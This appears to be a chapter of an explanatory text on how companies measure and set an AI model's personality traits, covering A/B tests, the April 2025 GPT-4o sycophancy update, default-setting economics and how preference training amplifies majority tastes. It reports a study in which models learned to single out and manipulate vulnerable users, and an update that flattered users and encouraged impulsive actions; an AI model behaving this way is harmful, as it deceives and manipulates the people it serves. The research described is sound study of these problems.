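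Counting return visits includes everyone, even people who never rate replies. But it favors anything that brings people back, and companies can train for that directly. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, built a reward model from signals in users' behavior and used it to reject dull replies before users saw them. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users of Chai Research's platform, conversations grew up to 70 per cent longer and retention rose by more than 30 per cent. Longer conversations are presumably welcome on a platform for chatting, but on a general assistant they could mean that people are having trouble getting an answer.

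A company can end up with a model that is good at retaining users without training it for retention. If the company tests several candidates for each update and always releases the one with the highest return rate, over many updates it selects for whatever keeps people coming back. That may be better answers, but it may also be flattery or a habit of ending every reply with another question.

People who leave distort the other measures too. Suppose the plain version in the invented test has an average rating of 4.0, and compliments raise one camp's average to 4.3 and lower the other's to 3.6, for an overall average of 4.02. If a quarter of the second camp then stops using the assistant, the average among the remaining users rises to about 4.07. Measured satisfaction would improve because some of the least satisfied users had left. The company should count how many people stop using each version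 and include them when it compares the two. It can also compare complaint rates, because complaints in an A/B test, unlike those on a forum, come from a known number of users. A difference between 30 complaints per 10,000 users of one version and 10 per 10,000 of the other is meaningful, even though most annoyed people never write in.

All of these averages can hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, of whom as few as 2 per cent were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to identify those users and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. If such a model lowered satisfaction by one point among that 2 per cent, the overall average would fall by only 0.02 points.

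### Novelty and short tests

Researchers at Microsoft use "novelty" for effects of a change that wear off as people get used to it, and "primacy" for effects that take time to build. In *Novelty and Primacy*, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) give an example from the msn.com homepage, where Microsoft replaced a button for Outlook.com with one that opened its Mail app. Clicks rose by 28 per cent on that button and by 27 per cent on the one next to it, but the gain shrank rapidly each day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe that people clicked the button expecting their usual inbox, then tried the neighboring button to see whether it was broken too. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying users.

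People may also enjoy compliments more when they are new. Luca, who came to suspect that he was being love-bombed, would have counted as a satisfied user in a one-week test. Users can also become divided during a test, if everyone enjoys the praise at first and only some people tire of it.

Plotting the effect against the number of days each person has used the new version can mislead, because the people with the most days are the most loyal users and may have different tastes. Sadeghi and colleagues describe a cleaner method that uses three random groups. To test praise, one group would get plain replies for four weeks, another would get compliments for all four, and a third would switch from plain replies to compliments after two. In the last two weeks, the second and third groups differ only in how long they have had the complimentary assistant. If the second group likes it less than the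 third does, the appeal is wearing off. A four-week test still can't show what would happen after six months. The longer experiment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tracked people's preferences over 20 daily sessions and also varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship with them, which made it possible to separate the effect of that intensity from the effect of time.

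### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into several of these problems at once when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened in unusual detail. The company had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in a year. It typically tested many small changes separately and then combined them.

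This time, one change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Others involved memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also thought the thumbs data probably made matters worse, because users can favor agreeable replies.

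Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard tests, which generally looked good, and an A/B test with a small number of users. The A/B test measured thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in aggregate, and the users seemed to like the new model. Experienced staff also talked to the model, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some said it felt slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, so the company had no number to weigh against the favorable A/B result, and it decided to launch.

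The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

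*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a later *New York Times* article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the update, which employees called HH, was one of a handful of finalists. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return daily. By then, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure at the company. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH prolonged conversations too readily and validated users too much.

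The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had identified the specific problem, in addition to having a vague unease, and still went by the metrics.

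The rollback did not get rid of the flattery either. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, called GG internally, partly to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them.

OpenAI then changed its rules for launches. It promised to treat behavioral problems, including problems with personality, as reasons to block a release even when the A/B test looks good. It also added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early phase before some launches for users who want to give feedback. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily instead.

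OpenAI continued to count return visits. A spokesperson told the *Times* that the company watches them because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to", which is a reasonable but limited argument. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT warned staff of severe competitive pressure and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

It is unclear whether the reaction was split between test users who liked HH and a public that was angry about it. OpenAI published no breakdown by user group, and the *Times* gives no return rates. Perhaps most people liked HH and a vocal minority hated it. Or perhaps the same people who enjoyed being told that their ideas were brilliant changed their minds when they saw the chatbot tell someone that a "soggy cereal" café had potential. Users later protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which led to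 its return, but the protests don't show what those users had thought of HH. The case does show that OpenAI's measure was flawed, since it favored an update that the company itself soon judged to be bad for users.

### When people prefer advice that misleads them

Flattery can win an A/B test without dividing users if nearly everyone likes it and doesn't notice the harm it does them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds.

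Participants rated the replies that took their side 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the source more, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Those replies also made them more certain they were right, by 25 per cent in the live chats and by up to 62 per cent in the imagined disputes, and 10 to 28 per cent less willing to apologize or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had received the critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received the flattering one.

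The critical replies expressed disapproval of what the user had done, so part of the preference may have been a dislike of being told off. Ibrahim and colleagues compared an affirming model with a neutral one and still found a preference for the affirming model. In their longest study, they assigned 1,364 people to an affirming, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks. People with the affirming model consistently found the conversations more helpful and increasingly felt that it understood them. But they also became slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral model (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). A company that looked only at conversation ratings would have released the affirming version, even after testing it for three weeks.

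In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied a reply's manner (warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like) separately from its verdict. The verdict had a large effect on how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, while the manner had no significant effect on either. Participants saw a single reply about an imagined dispute, but the result supports treating a friendly tone as separate from taking the user's side.

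Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the preference for flattery depended on demographics, personality or attitudes to AI, and found no significant differences. This is weak evidence that everyone likes flattery equally. Each person saw only one kind of reply, and age and general personality traits may be poor predictors of who likes praise. Differences between groups are also harder to detect than an overall effect unless they are large.

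Ratings can still reveal failures. Even in its post-mortem, OpenAI defended its thumbs data, saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Han and colleagues found that Love reactions generally correlated positively with helpfulness, even though training for the reactions lowered the helpfulness score, and that users often gave hearts to factual answers they believed were correct. New users who gave more thumbs-down ratings on their first day were less likely to be active in their second week, though this may partly reflect who those users were. A sudden rise in thumbs-down ratings after an update is therefore worth investigating, and a company can ask users who press the button whether they objected to the answer or to the way the assistant put it. OpenAI's tests missed the trouble with HH, which the company recognized only after two days of watching early use and reading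 users' feedback.

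## Choosing between a default, an opt-in setting and personalization

A company that finds its users really are divided over a trait must decide which of them get the trait without asking for it. Employers make a similar decision when they choose whether to enroll new staff in a workplace pension automatically, and much of the theory of defaults comes from economists and lawyers who studied such choices.

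Users lose satisfaction when an assistant has a trait they don't want or lacks one they do. Suppose 100 people use an assistant that could open its replies with compliments. Sixty of them want the compliments, and each loses 1 unit of satisfaction without them. The other 40 dislike compliments, and each loses 5 units with them. If nobody ever changes a setting, users lose a total of 40 × 5 = 200 units if everyone gets compliments and 60 × 1 = 60 units if no one does. The company should therefore leave the compliments out, even though most users want them.

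The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2012), in *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, generally advises organizations to pick the default that most people would choose if they were well informed. He makes an exception when the minority feels more strongly. If 55 per cent of people slightly prefer one rule and 45 per cent strongly prefer another, he thinks the second is probably the better default.

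### The cost of switching

Users who can change a setting may avoid some of the mismatch cost. Switching has a cost of its own, though, because they have to learn that the setting exists, find it and work out what it does. Sensible users put up with whichever costs them less. If m is a user's mismatch cost under a given default and k is the cost of switching, that user bears the smaller of the two, and adding up all the users gives

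cost of a default = sum of min(m, k).

The best default is the one with the lowest total. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) built a fuller model of this kind for the 401(k), a retirement account offered by American employers. In their model, the mismatch cost grows with the square of the gap between the default savings rate and the rate that suits the employee, so doubling the gap quadruples the cost.

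Suppose the effort of switching the compliments on or off counts as a loss of 3 units. If the default is "on", the 40 people who dislike compliments switch them off, because 3 is less than 5, and the total loss falls from 200 to 120. If the default is "off", the 60 who want compliments don't switch, because they would lose 3 units to gain 1, and the total loss stays at 60.

The better default changes when the burden of switching falls below 1.5 units. At 0.5 units, everyone with the wrong version switches, so the majority's preferred version is the better default because fewer people then have to switch.

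| Default | Nobody switches | Switching costs 3 | Switching costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliments on | 200 | 120 | 20 |
| Compliments off | 60 | 60 | 30 |

The figures in the last column apply only if everyone finds the switch. If only a share f of users with the wrong version find it, the figure is 200 − 180f for "on" and 60 − 30f for "off". "On" then has the lower figure only if more than 93 per cent of them find it.

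### How strongly defaults hold

Pension research gives little reason to expect that most people will change a default. According to Carroll and colleagues, enrolling new staff automatically can raise participation by more than 50 percentage points. At first, about three-quarters of participants keep both the savings rate and the investments their employer picked.

Defaults also affect choices outside pensions. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people in *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019). Each set compared an opt-out choice, where people have something unless they decline it, with an opt-in choice, where they must ask for it. In the 38 sets that measured a yes-or-no choice, people were about 27 percentage points more likely to end up with the option when it was the default. Across all 58, the average effect was 0.68 standard deviations.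 Journals sometimes leave out disappointing results, which would inflate this average, but a check for missing studies suggested that the true effect might be larger. Jachimowicz and colleagues advise caution about that check because the results varied so much.

The default had a clear effect in the expected direction in 46 of the sets, no clear effect in ten, and the opposite effect in two. Defaults had a stronger effect on consumer decisions and a weaker one on environmental decisions. The effect was also stronger when people saw the default as a recommendation or as something they already had. An assistant's personality fits the conditions for a stronger effect, because it is part of a consumer product and users have it from their first message. However, the search for studies ended in May 2017, so none involved a chatbot like ChatGPT. People rarely think about organ donation or pension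 forms, but they encounter an assistant's personality in every reply, so they have many more chances to get annoyed and do something about it.

Sunstein gives three reasons why people stay with a default. They put off changing it, they assume that somebody sensible chose it, and they treat whatever they would give up as a loss. Even a trivial effort can be enough to keep them from switching. He cites a television study in which a 10 per cent rise in one program's audience raised the audience of the next program on the channel by 2 to 3 per cent, although viewers only had to press a button to leave.

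Defaults have less effect on people with strong preferences. In America, both spouses keep their names by default, yet about 80 per cent of women change theirs. When a British savings plan set the default contribution at 12 per cent of income, only about a quarter of employees were still contributing that much after a year. This is reassuring for the 40 users who hate compliments, as they are the most likely to look for a way to turn them off. But the employees who stayed at 12 per cent tended to have lower incomes, perhaps because they had more to worry about. Users who put up with an unwelcome default may likewise have less time to spare.

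*The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports four experiments in which the default had a larger effect when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they took longer. If that applies to assistants, a user who stops to consider whether they want compliments will often choose according to their own taste, regardless of the default.

Sunstein suggests comparing how many people opt out under each candidate default. If 2 per cent leave one and 50 per cent leave the other, the first is probably better. The comparison is useful only if switching is fairly easy. If the burden of switching were 6 units in the invented case, nobody would opt out under either default, although users would still lose 200 units under "on" and 60 under "off".

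### Asking users to choose

Sunstein compares three arrangements. An impersonal default is the same for everyone, active choosing requires people to decide for themselves, and a personalized default depends on what the organization knows about the person. An opt-in setting is an impersonal default that users can change. Under active choosing, the assistant would ask each new user whether they want compliments and wait for an answer.

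Carroll and colleagues studied an American financial firm that had unintentionally used active choosing. Until November 1997, the firm told new employees to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join its 401(k) plan. Only 5 per cent failed to return the form, although there was no formal penalty for ignoring it. The firm then moved to a telephone system, under which employees stayed outside the plan unless they called to join. Three months after starting work, employees who had received the form were 28 percentage points more likely to have enrolled than those under the telephone system. Those who received the form also immediately chose savings rates that similar employees took up to 30 months to reach under the telephone system.

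The firm made other changes at the same time, such as beginning to offer loans and more investment funds, which should have made the plan more attractive to the telephone group. Carroll and colleagues therefore think that 28 points understates the effect, but they could not separate the effect of having to choose from the effect of using paper rather than a telephone.

A reminder is much weaker than a required answer. Researchers mailed a survey about retirement saving to 1,503 employees of another company who had not joined its plan. Of the 123 who replied, and so must have thought about the subject, 3.3 per cent enrolled within four months, compared with 3.7 per cent of those who did not reply. Giving employees a card with the savings rate and investments already filled in, which they only had to sign and post, worked better. The card and a similar web page raised participation by 10 to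 25 percentage points. Announcing that an assistant has a praise setting may achieve as little as the survey did, while a one-tap question below a reply would be more like the card.

Carroll and colleagues explain the delay with a model of procrastination. Filling in a form is more trouble on some days than on others, so waiting for a convenient moment can make sense. But people also give too much weight to today's effort compared with later benefits, so they wait longer than they themselves would want. As a result, someone with a moderately bad default can end up worse off than someone with a terrible one, because a terrible default prompts people to act at once.

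The best policy depends on how much people's needs vary and how badly they procrastinate. If needs are similar and people procrastinate little, the employer should set the default in the middle. If needs vary more, it may do better with a default at one end of the range, so that people at the other end switch quickly. If people procrastinate badly, the employer should make them choose, even when their needs differ only slightly.

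This complicates the case for leaving compliments out. So far the losses of 1 and 5 units have been totals, but suppose they recur every month and that switching adds a one-time loss of 3 units. If compliments are off and none of the 60 people who want them switches, they lose 60 × 12 = 720 units in a year. If compliments are on and the 40 people who dislike them switch immediately, they lose 40 × 3 = 120 units. "On" is now the better default, because the people who dislike it are the most likely to change the setting.

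It would be risky for a company to rely on that argument. If nobody switched, the total for "on" would be 2,400 units in a year, and it falls below 720 only if about 74 per cent of the annoyed users switch at once. Employees seldom resign over a savings rate, but someone who dislikes an assistant's tone can close the window and never return. The total for asking all 100 users at the start would be 300 units, even if answering took as much effort as finding the setting, and the result would not depend on users changing the setting themselves.

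Active choosing works best when people know what they want. Carroll and colleagues recommend it for savings rates, where employees have sensible views, but not for investments, where many employees know little and a well-chosen default would probably serve them better. Most people know whether they enjoy compliments, but they may not know how they will feel after an AI model has given them fifty. This is a reason to ask for their preference after a few days of use instead of on the first screen.

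People would quickly feel overwhelmed if they had to choose actively in every context, as Sunstein argues in *Deciding by Default* (2013). An assistant has dozens of traits, and few users would complete a questionnaire about all of them. It makes sense for companies to ask only about traits where the wrong setting would be a serious problem both for users who want the trait and for those who don't.

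### Guessing each user's taste

If a model could infer each user's taste perfectly, it could match its personality to that taste without anyone having to choose. Sunstein expects personalized defaults to offer nearly all the benefits of active choosing without the trouble, as long as they are accurate, people can opt out, and the organization that sets them deserves trust.

Suppose the model guesses each user's taste correctly with probability a. A wrong guess costs 1 unit for each of the 60 people who want compliments and 5 units for each of the 40 who don't, so the expected cost is

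(1 − a) × (60 × 1 + 40 × 5) = 260(1 − a).

Leaving compliments out for everyone causes a total loss of 60 units. Personalization causes a smaller expected loss only if a, the probability that the model guesses a user's preference correctly, is above about 77 per cent. At 70 per cent, the expected loss would be 78 units. If a setting lets users correct a wrong guess, those who dislike compliments lose 3 units instead of 5. The expected loss then falls to 180(1 − a), and the model needs to be right only 67 per cent of the time.

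Overall accuracy can still be a poor guide, because the two kinds of mistake have different costs. Compare two models when nobody corrects their guesses:

| | Recognizes people who want compliments | Recognizes people who dislike them | Overall accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 50% | 90% | 66% | 50 |
| Eager model | 90% | 50% | 74% | 106 |

The cautious model is wrong more often than the eager one, but it does better than leaving compliments off for everyone, and the eager model does worse. If p is the probability that a user wants compliments, giving them is worthwhile only if p × 1 > (1 − p) × 5, so p must be above 5/6, or about 83 per cent. The model should leave compliments out for everyone else, including users it knows nothing about. A company has to find out with its own users whether a real system can predict preferences this accurately.

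Personalization has other drawbacks. The company has to collect and keep information about people, some of whom will object. People also learn less about their own tastes when they never have to choose, and a default based on past behavior tends to give them more of the same. The New Rambler's *Affording Choice*, a review of a later book by Sunstein, replies that a good algorithm could deliberately add some variety. An assistant could occasionally compliment someone who usually gets no compliments and see how they respond. In the invented case, each attempt would risk losing 5 units for a possible gain of 1, so the attempts should be rare.

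### Problems with adding up costs

Nobody can measure lost satisfaction in units, and a person who rates their annoyance at 8 out of 10 may feel no worse than someone who rates it 4. But the company doesn't need exact figures. Suppose 60 people want compliments, 40 dislike them, and nobody changes the setting. "Off" is the better default if the wrong setting bothers each person who dislikes compliments more than 1.5 times as much as it bothers each person who wants them. An estimated ratio of 5 could be three times too high without changing the decision, but if the estimate is 1.6, the company doesn't really know which default is better.

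What people say also depends on what they already have. Sunstein asked one group of law students how much salary they would give up for two extra weeks of vacation, and another group how much a firm would have to pay them to give up the same two weeks. The median answers were $6,000 and $13,000. Similarly, users who are used to compliments may say they would miss them twice as much as new users would. In the invented case, this would raise the estimated loss from "off" from 60 to 120, which is still below 200, but it could easily change a closer decision. A company can check for this by asking both people who have had compliments for a month and people who have not.

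Exaggeration is harder to rule out. If the 60 people who want compliments realize that the company adds up the answers, each of them can claim to lose 5 units instead of 1. The total loss from "off" then appears to be 300 units, and compliments become the default. The company could limit exaggeration by giving everyone ten points to divide among several traits, so that anyone who exaggerates about compliments has fewer points left for jokes or emoji. It can also look at what people do. Someone who takes 3 units of trouble to remove compliments presumably expects to gain at least 3 units, although people who do nothing reveal much less.

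Even honest and comparable answers measure only what users like. Cheng and colleagues' participants gave higher ratings to replies that took their side in a dispute, but those replies made them less willing to apologize. The other person in the dispute is also worse off, and has no say in how the user sets up the assistant. Sunstein argues that the case for a rule nobody can opt out of is strong when a choice seriously harms others. A compliment before a correct answer is unlikely to harm anyone else, but an assistant that always says the user is right may well harm others, so the company should not base its decision about that trait on total user satisfaction.

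The company's own interests can also distort the decision. In 2010 the US Federal Reserve barred banks from charging certain overdraft fees unless customers had agreed to them. The banks wanted the fees, so they let customers agree by pressing a button on a cash machine, and one bank described this option as keeping the account "working the same". Many customers agreed. Similarly, a company whose users return more often when flattered could turn flattery off by default and then keep inviting people to turn it on. The formula would then include a low switching cost, but many people would have switched because of the invitations.

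### Favoring what both camps accept

A company that doesn't trust its cost estimates can look for a style that both camps find acceptable. One way is to multiply the approval rates of the groups instead of averaging them. Suppose that two camps of equal size judge two styles of praise:

| | First camp | Second camp | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent compliments | 98% | 45% | 71.5% | 0.44 |
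| Occasional, specific compliments | 80% | 60% | 70% | 0.48 |

Frequent compliments have the higher average, but most of the second camp rejects them. Occasional compliments have the higher product because a low rate in either camp pulls the product down sharply. If everyone in one camp rejects a style, its product is zero, however popular it is in the other.

This method comes from Polis, an open-source platform on which people propose statements and vote on one another's. Governments, academics and independent media have used it, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to ask 1,002 American adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues then turned the votes into a constitution, a list of principles for training a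 model (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements that could not guide a model, 275 remained. Software identified two groups of participants based on how they voted. For each statement, it estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree, then multiplied the two probabilities to get a score. The scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with an average of 0.64.

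Huang and colleagues kept statements that scored at least 0.723. With two groups, a statement needs about 85 per cent approval in each to reach that score, so both styles of praise in the table would have failed. They had no theoretical reason for this cutoff. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95, the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. A model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its principles, and their tests could not show whether the two groups of voters would have preferred the model trained on the public's constitution.

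Multiplying the groups' approval rates also has weaknesses. A small group counts as much as a large one, which protects minorities but lets a handful of people veto nearly anything. The score also depends on how many groups the software finds, since 80 per cent approval in every group gives 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. Nor does it reflect how strongly people feel. If everyone in the invented case's group of 60 approves of compliments and everyone in the group of 40 rejects them, "on" and "off" both score zero, so the method can't help in choosing between them.

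The method is more useful for finding a third option. Suppose the assistant compliments people only when they have done something unusual, and this causes everyone 0.5 units of dissatisfaction, because one camp would like more compliments and the other would like fewer. The total is 50, compared with 60 for "off", so the compromise causes less dissatisfaction as well as getting more approval. If it caused the people who dislike compliments 1 unit each, the total would be 70, and "off" would cause less dissatisfaction. A compromise is therefore worth testing, but a company shouldn't assume it will work, because some halfway versions please nobody.

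For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked sets of four replies to requests on sensitive subjects. A reasoning model ranked the same replies according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI proposed changes to the Spec based on preferences the participants shared. It acknowledged that on some questions "no single default will satisfy everyone" and suggested that it might eventually define several defaults for people with different values. It also noted that participants had judged each behavior in isolation, without weighing one principle against another.

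*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) analyzes another part of the same study, which recorded how much people cared. Participants rated criteria for a good reply from −10 (the model should avoid this) to 10 (the model should do this). Averaging these ratings is much like adding up mismatch costs. In the invented case, 60 ratings of +1 and 40 of −5 average −1.4, so the company would leave compliments out. Like the average effect in an A/B test, an average rating can hide how divided people are.

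Hitzig and colleagues released the data in two versions. The full version keeps conflicting criteria, while the core version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per request that don't conflict. The researchers say the core version often reflects participants' dominant views. Both versions, when used as scoring guides, matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three-quarters of pairs of new replies, but they predicted an individual's choice only slightly more than 60 per cent of the time.

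Polis records whether each group agrees but not how strongly. The core version of CoVal accounts for how strongly people feel, but it doesn't separate them into groups. A company choosing a default for praise could collect ratings like CoVal's and average them within each group to see which groups lose from a given default and by how much.

### A procedure for deciding

A company can work through five questions in order and stop as soon as one of them settles the matter.

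1. Does the trait affect truth or welfare? The company can generate the same replies with more and less of the trait and compare them. If the facts, the verdict or the advice change, it should set the behavior for everyone instead of leaving it to taste. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) draws a similar line between tone, which context can shift, and truthfulness, which it can't.

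2. Does the split follow people or situations? If the same people want compliments on their poems and none on their code, the model should vary its manner with the task, and nobody needs a setting. If people disagree about the same poem, the company has to continue.

3. Which error costs more? The company multiplies the size of each camp by its members' typical loss and chooses the cheaper mistake as its provisional default. When the totals are close, or the estimates are too rough to trust, it should test a milder version of the trait and check approval in each camp separately.

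4. Will users find the setting? What matters is the share of people with the wrong version who change it, not the share of all users who open the menu. If nearly all of them do, the default can follow the majority. If few do, the company should keep the provisional default and consider asking people directly, especially when the losses continue month after month.

5. How well can the model infer taste? The company should measure its mistakes in each camp separately and give people the trait only when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, which in the invented case means being at least 83 per cent sure. It should keep the setting, so that people can correct a wrong guess, and everyone whose taste remains unclear should get the provisional default.

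## Training a default on divided preferences and changing it later

A company that decides to leave compliments out of its default can still end up with an assistant that gives them constantly if it trains the model on preference data in which 60 per cent of raters chose the complimentary reply. This is because training greatly amplifies a majority preference.

### How 60 per cent of raters becomes 98 per cent of replies

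Suppose that, before this stage of training, the model opens half its replies with a compliment. The developer first trains a reward model on the raters' choices. The formula given earlier for predicting choices from scores, known as the Bradley–Terry formula, also works in reverse. If a share P of people choose reply A over reply B, the gap between the two scores is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

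At 60 per cent, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

The developer then trains the assistant to earn high scores, but subtracts a penalty for departing from the starting model, so that it doesn't drift into strange text that happens to score well. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this penalty as the most popular safeguard of its kind as of 2026. Training maximizes

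average score − β × KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new mix of replies has moved from the old one, and β is the weight of the penalty. The best mix multiplies each reply's old share by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. With two kinds of reply, this means

new odds = old odds × (P / (1 − P))^(1/β).

If β is 0.1, the exponent is 10, and 1.5 to the tenth power is about 58. Odds of 1 to 1 become 58 to 1, so the share of replies with a compliment rises from 50 to 98 per cent.

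The penalty is too small to prevent this. Raising the rate of compliments from 50 to 98 per cent earns the assistant about 0.20 extra points per reply, while the penalty subtracts 0.06. Even if the assistant complimented everyone, the penalty would be only 0.07.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove a version of this result and report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often the assistant would give compliments after training if it gave them 50 per cent of the time before.

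| Raters who choose the compliment | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

In a survey of 1,000 people, a result of 51 per cent is statistically indistinguishable from a tie, but training on it with the lightest penalty would make the model put a compliment in nearly every reply.

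These figures assume that training reaches the best possible mix, but developers often stop earlier. The figures also depend on how often the model gave compliments before training. If it did so in only 1 per cent of its replies, the same 60–40 preference would raise that to 37 per cent when β is 0.1.

Enlarging a majority can be useful when the disagreement is only noise, because a model that follows the majority can then be more reliable than any one rater. Raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and Slocum and colleagues note that researchers attribute much of this to random error. But the majority grows by the same amount whether the other 40 raters were careless or really dislike compliments, so a company needs to find out which before training.

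Researchers disagree about why models settle on one kind of reply. Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty, because a single weight controls both how varied the replies are and how closely they follow the starting model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the cause is instead the goal of maximizing the average score, and that the problem occurs even when developers tune the penalty carefully. The second explanation seems better in the two-reply case, since an assistant trained with no penalty would compliment everyone.

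Slocum and colleagues address this by giving variety its own weight. With a weight of 1, the assistant in the example would compliment people in 60 per cent of its replies, matching the split among raters. In practice, their method worked best between this setting and the usual one, because too much variety lowered quality.

More variety would not do much for users who disagree about a trait, because the assistant would still hand out compliments without regard to who wants them. Take again the 60 people who each lose 1 unit of satisfaction without compliments and the 40 who each lose 5 with them. If a share q of replies contains a compliment, the total loss is

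60 × (1 − q) + 40 × 5q = 60 + 140q.

That is 197 units at 98 per cent, 144 at 60 per cent and 60 with no praise. Matching the raters' 60 per cent is better than praising almost every time, but still much worse than leaving praise out.

### What a choice leaves out

Training favors compliments in this example because a choice between two replies does not record how strongly the rater felt.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more serious example. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices between replies, and most of the customers come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but the students who need the grant may not learn how they could afford college.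 Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that relies only on such choices can always rank replies by users' average satisfaction, even with unlimited data.

Choices carry some information about the strength of preferences if people with mild preferences choose inconsistently. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that they do. Suppose the 60 people who mildly like compliments choose them 73 per cent of the time, and the 40 who hate them choose them 1 per cent of the time. Only 44 per cent of all choices then favor compliments, and training moves the model away from them. If the 60 choose compliments 99 per cent of the time, most choices again favor compliments, and training moves the model toward them. The company could find out which case applies by showing raters the same pair twice.

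Gölz and colleagues measure how badly a training method can go wrong by taking the best average satisfaction any model could achieve and dividing it by the average the method achieves. For standard training with a limit on departures from the starting model, this ratio can grow exponentially in the worst case as people's choices become more decisive. Under some ways of picking the pairs of replies for people to compare, the ratio has no upper limit even when decisiveness is fixed. A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, has the best possible worst-case guarantee in their setting. Instead of scoring replies, it looks for a mix of replies that no other permitted mix would beat in a head-to-head vote. But it would not help with a simple choice between compliments and no compliments, because compliments win that vote 60 to 40.

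### Hidden groups and the Borda count

The majority's favorite style does not always win when there are more than two to compare. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks replies by their Borda count, which is how often people prefer a reply to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The reward model is trained without information about which rater made which choice, so it combines different groups' preferences without anyone having decided how much each group should count.

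Say 55 raters like frequent compliments best, then occasional ones, then none. The other 45 like occasional compliments best, then none, then frequent ones.

| Style | Preferred to frequent | Preferred to occasional | Preferred to none | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent compliments | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Occasional compliments | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| No compliments | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

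Frequent compliments beat every other style in a direct vote, but occasional compliments have the highest Borda count because nobody ranks them last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Borda count favors broadly acceptable replies over polarizing ones. That seems to suit a divisive trait, but critics have long complained that the rule rewards blandness.

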